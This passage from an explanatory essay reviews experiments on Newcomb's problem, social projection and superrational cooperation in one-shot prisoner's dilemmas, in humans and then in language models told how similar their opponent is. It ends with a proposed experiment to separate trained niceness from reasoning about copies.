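| Experiment | Participants | Took one box |
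|---|---|---|
| MacCrimmon and Larson, 1979 | 19 | 89% |
| Shafir and Tversky, 1992 | 40 | 65% |
| Game show, first version | 99 | 85% |
| Game show, second version | 92 | 34% |

The second version of the game show added a sentence explaining that the machine collected its information before the participant arrived. The researchers also added to the questions that checked whether people understood the rules. The original questions covered only what a participant would receive if the prediction was right, and the new ones covered cases where it was wrong. The researchers suspect that the new questions mattered more than the extra sentence, because Shafir and Tversky had included a similar explanation and most of their participants still took one box.

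If the researchers are right, the first set of questions directed people's attention to the two outcomes in which choice and prediction match. Most people in that experiment took one box. When the questions covered all four outcomes, most took both boxes. A superrational player knows about the two outcomes in which choice and prediction differ and has a reason to ignore them, but many of the one-boxers in the first experiment may not have thought about them. The two experiments aren't fully comparable, though, because the researchers recruited the groups through different websites and excluded about 71 per cent of each, mostly for failing checks on attention or understanding.

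The two-boxers don't seem to have been following CDT very closely either. The researchers asked everyone to imagine waking up the next morning, briefly unable to remember what they had chosen. A causal decision theorist who took the $1,000 should still hope to learn that she refused it, because that would mean she was almost certainly a millionaire. But in the second experiment, 56 of the 61 two-boxers said they would rather learn that they had taken the $1,000.

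Lewis argued that the prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem, so a better test would give the same people both problems and check whether those who cooperate also one-box. Shafir and Tversky's experiments can't show this from overall rates alone. Even a consistent evidential reasoner might one-box but defect, if she trusts a computer program to predict her choice but doubts that a stranger will match it.

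### Expecting others to choose alike

There is good evidence that people expect others to choose as they do themselves, a tendency psychologists call "social projection". *Expectations and Decisions in the Volunteer's Dilemma* reviews work showing that people in social dilemmas expect others to prefer the same option they do. It also argues that a player in an anonymous one-shot game would be wrong to ignore her own choice, even though it is a sample of one, because it is one of the few pieces of evidence she has.

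The same paper argues that a player who projects can expect only mutual cooperation or mutual defection, so even a selfish player has no reason not to cooperate and needs no magical belief to do it. This is very close to Hofstadter's argument, and causal decision theorists can reject both for the same reason. The paper's argument also goes beyond the evidence about predictions, because a person may decide to cooperate for some other reason and only then use her decision to guess what others will do. She would be projecting but not reasoning superrationally, because in superrational reasoning the expectation that others will choose the same way comes first and helps determine the choice. Scott Buresh, one of Hofstadter's twenty friends, projected quite accurately and then defected.

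People's cooperation responds to the payoffs as evidential reasoning would predict. In 1965 Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah introduced a "cooperation index", (R − P)/(T − S), and found that people cooperate more as it rises. Several later studies had the same result. The matching threshold is 1/(1 + index), so a higher index means that a weaker match justifies cooperating. The index is 0.4 with Hofstadter's payoffs and 0.75 with Shafir and Tversky's. But the model of Nobandegani and colleagues, in which nobody thinks about matching, also reproduces the finding.

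Coordination games are no easier to interpret. In the Hi-Lo game, two players get 2 each if they both choose H, 1 each if they both choose L, and nothing if their choices differ. As *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* explains, projection gives a player a reason to choose H, but it is a psychological mechanism and not necessarily a rational one. Players might also choose H through team reasoning, in which they ask what would be best for the pair and then do their part. Superrational players would choose H too, so we can't tell from the choice alone which explanation is correct.

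Berger (2018), in *Co-action equilibrium fails to predict choices in mixed-strategy settings*, found no evidence of projection in a game where a formal version of the theory makes a more distinctive prediction. The theory predicts that players will randomise, which people may find hard for reasons unrelated to projection, so the result counts more against the formal theory than against the idea that people ever project.

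Experimenters can also vary how similar the players seem. Fischer and Savranevski cite studies in which people cooperated more in a one-shot game after learning that the other player had similar personality traits, had made the same choices in an earlier task, shared their nationality or had picked the same words to describe themselves. Matching choices in an earlier task might be reasonable evidence of matching choices in the next one. Nationality is much weaker evidence and an obvious source of goodwill. Kundu and colleagues mention an experiment in which people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday. A shared birthday is almost no evidence that two people reason alike, so at least some of the effect of similarity must come from liking people who resemble us. An experiment that combined similarity with Shafir and Tversky's bonus group could help separate the two explanations,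 because people should still like a similar opponent after they learn what he chose.

### Language models and their copies

Two conversations with the same large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) are two runs of one program, although their answers can differ because such models usually choose their words partly at random. Researchers can therefore use these models to test how players treat a near-exact copy. But developers also train models to be helpful and agreeable, so a model may cooperate because of that training and not because it is playing against a copy.

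In an early experiment described in *Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research* (2024), a language model cooperated in 65.4 per cent of one-shot dilemmas, compared with 37 per cent for people. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that more recent models consistently defect in a single round. But in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people whose partners kept changing cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time, while a Phi model cooperated 50 per cent of the time, a Gemma model 88 per cent, and a Qwen model always cooperated, so its choice didn't depend on how alike the players were.

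Kundu and colleagues tested nine models in a one-shot dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. They instructed each model to maximise its own points and told it that the other agent's decision-making was a certain percentage similar to its own. They explained that this meant how similarly the two agents reason when they face the same problem. Each model made ten decisions at each level of similarity:

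| Model | Similarity not mentioned | 80% similar | 100% similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | About 0% cooperate | About 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | About 0% | 70% | 0% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | About 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |

Trained niceness can't easily explain the first row, because the same six models defected when the prompt didn't mention similarity. Their written reasoning was also based mainly on their own points and hardly ever on the total for both players. Another language model classified these texts and found superrational reasoning in up to 96 per cent of them when the stated similarity was high.

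Some models took the percentage as the probability that the other agent would make the same choice as they did. They usually assumed that it would otherwise defect, which makes cooperating better above 50 per cent. A few assumed that it would otherwise do the opposite of what they did, which raises the threshold to 75 per cent. The six models in the first row all reached full cooperation between 60 and 80 per cent.

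GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other agent's choice as fixed, as CDT recommends, even at 100 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5's behaviour is harder to explain, since it stopped cooperating just where the argument for cooperating is strongest. Kundu and colleagues chose models partly because they were cheap and ran them with little reasoning effort, so more capable models may behave differently.

The models' cooperation seems to depend on whether the other player's choices match their own, rather than whether that player is a copy. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (2026), Za, Panos and Čuhel examined over 200,000 decisions by seven leading models. They found that the models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy. This is what superrationality requires, and it counts against the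 idea that models simply favour themselves.

Caspar Oesterheld and co-authors compiled a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems and found that more capable models gave answers more favourable to EDT. According to Kundu and colleagues, Anthropic found the same trend when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7. This is the reverse of the human studies, in which intelligence and deliberation were associated with defecting. But the two kinds of study measure different things, since a model that has read a great deal of decision theory may endorse EDT in answer to a question without acting on it in a game.

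A control in the same study gives the best reason to doubt that the models in the first row were reasoning carefully. Kundu and colleagues told models that the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which have no bearing on how an agent will choose. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated at high scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly treated the score as noise, but when it reached 100 per cent, one still cooperated about a quarter of the time and the other about two thirds. The original prompt had introduced similarity as a "twist", which may have been enough to suggest the familiar argument for cooperating with a twin, and a model can reproduce that argument without checking whether its premise is true.

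An experimenter could also use Shafir and Tversky's design here, by telling a model what its copy had already chosen. A model that had cooperated because it expected its copy to choose the same way should then defect, unless it was following a policy it would have committed to beforehand. A model that had cooperated because it was trained to be nice should keep cooperating.
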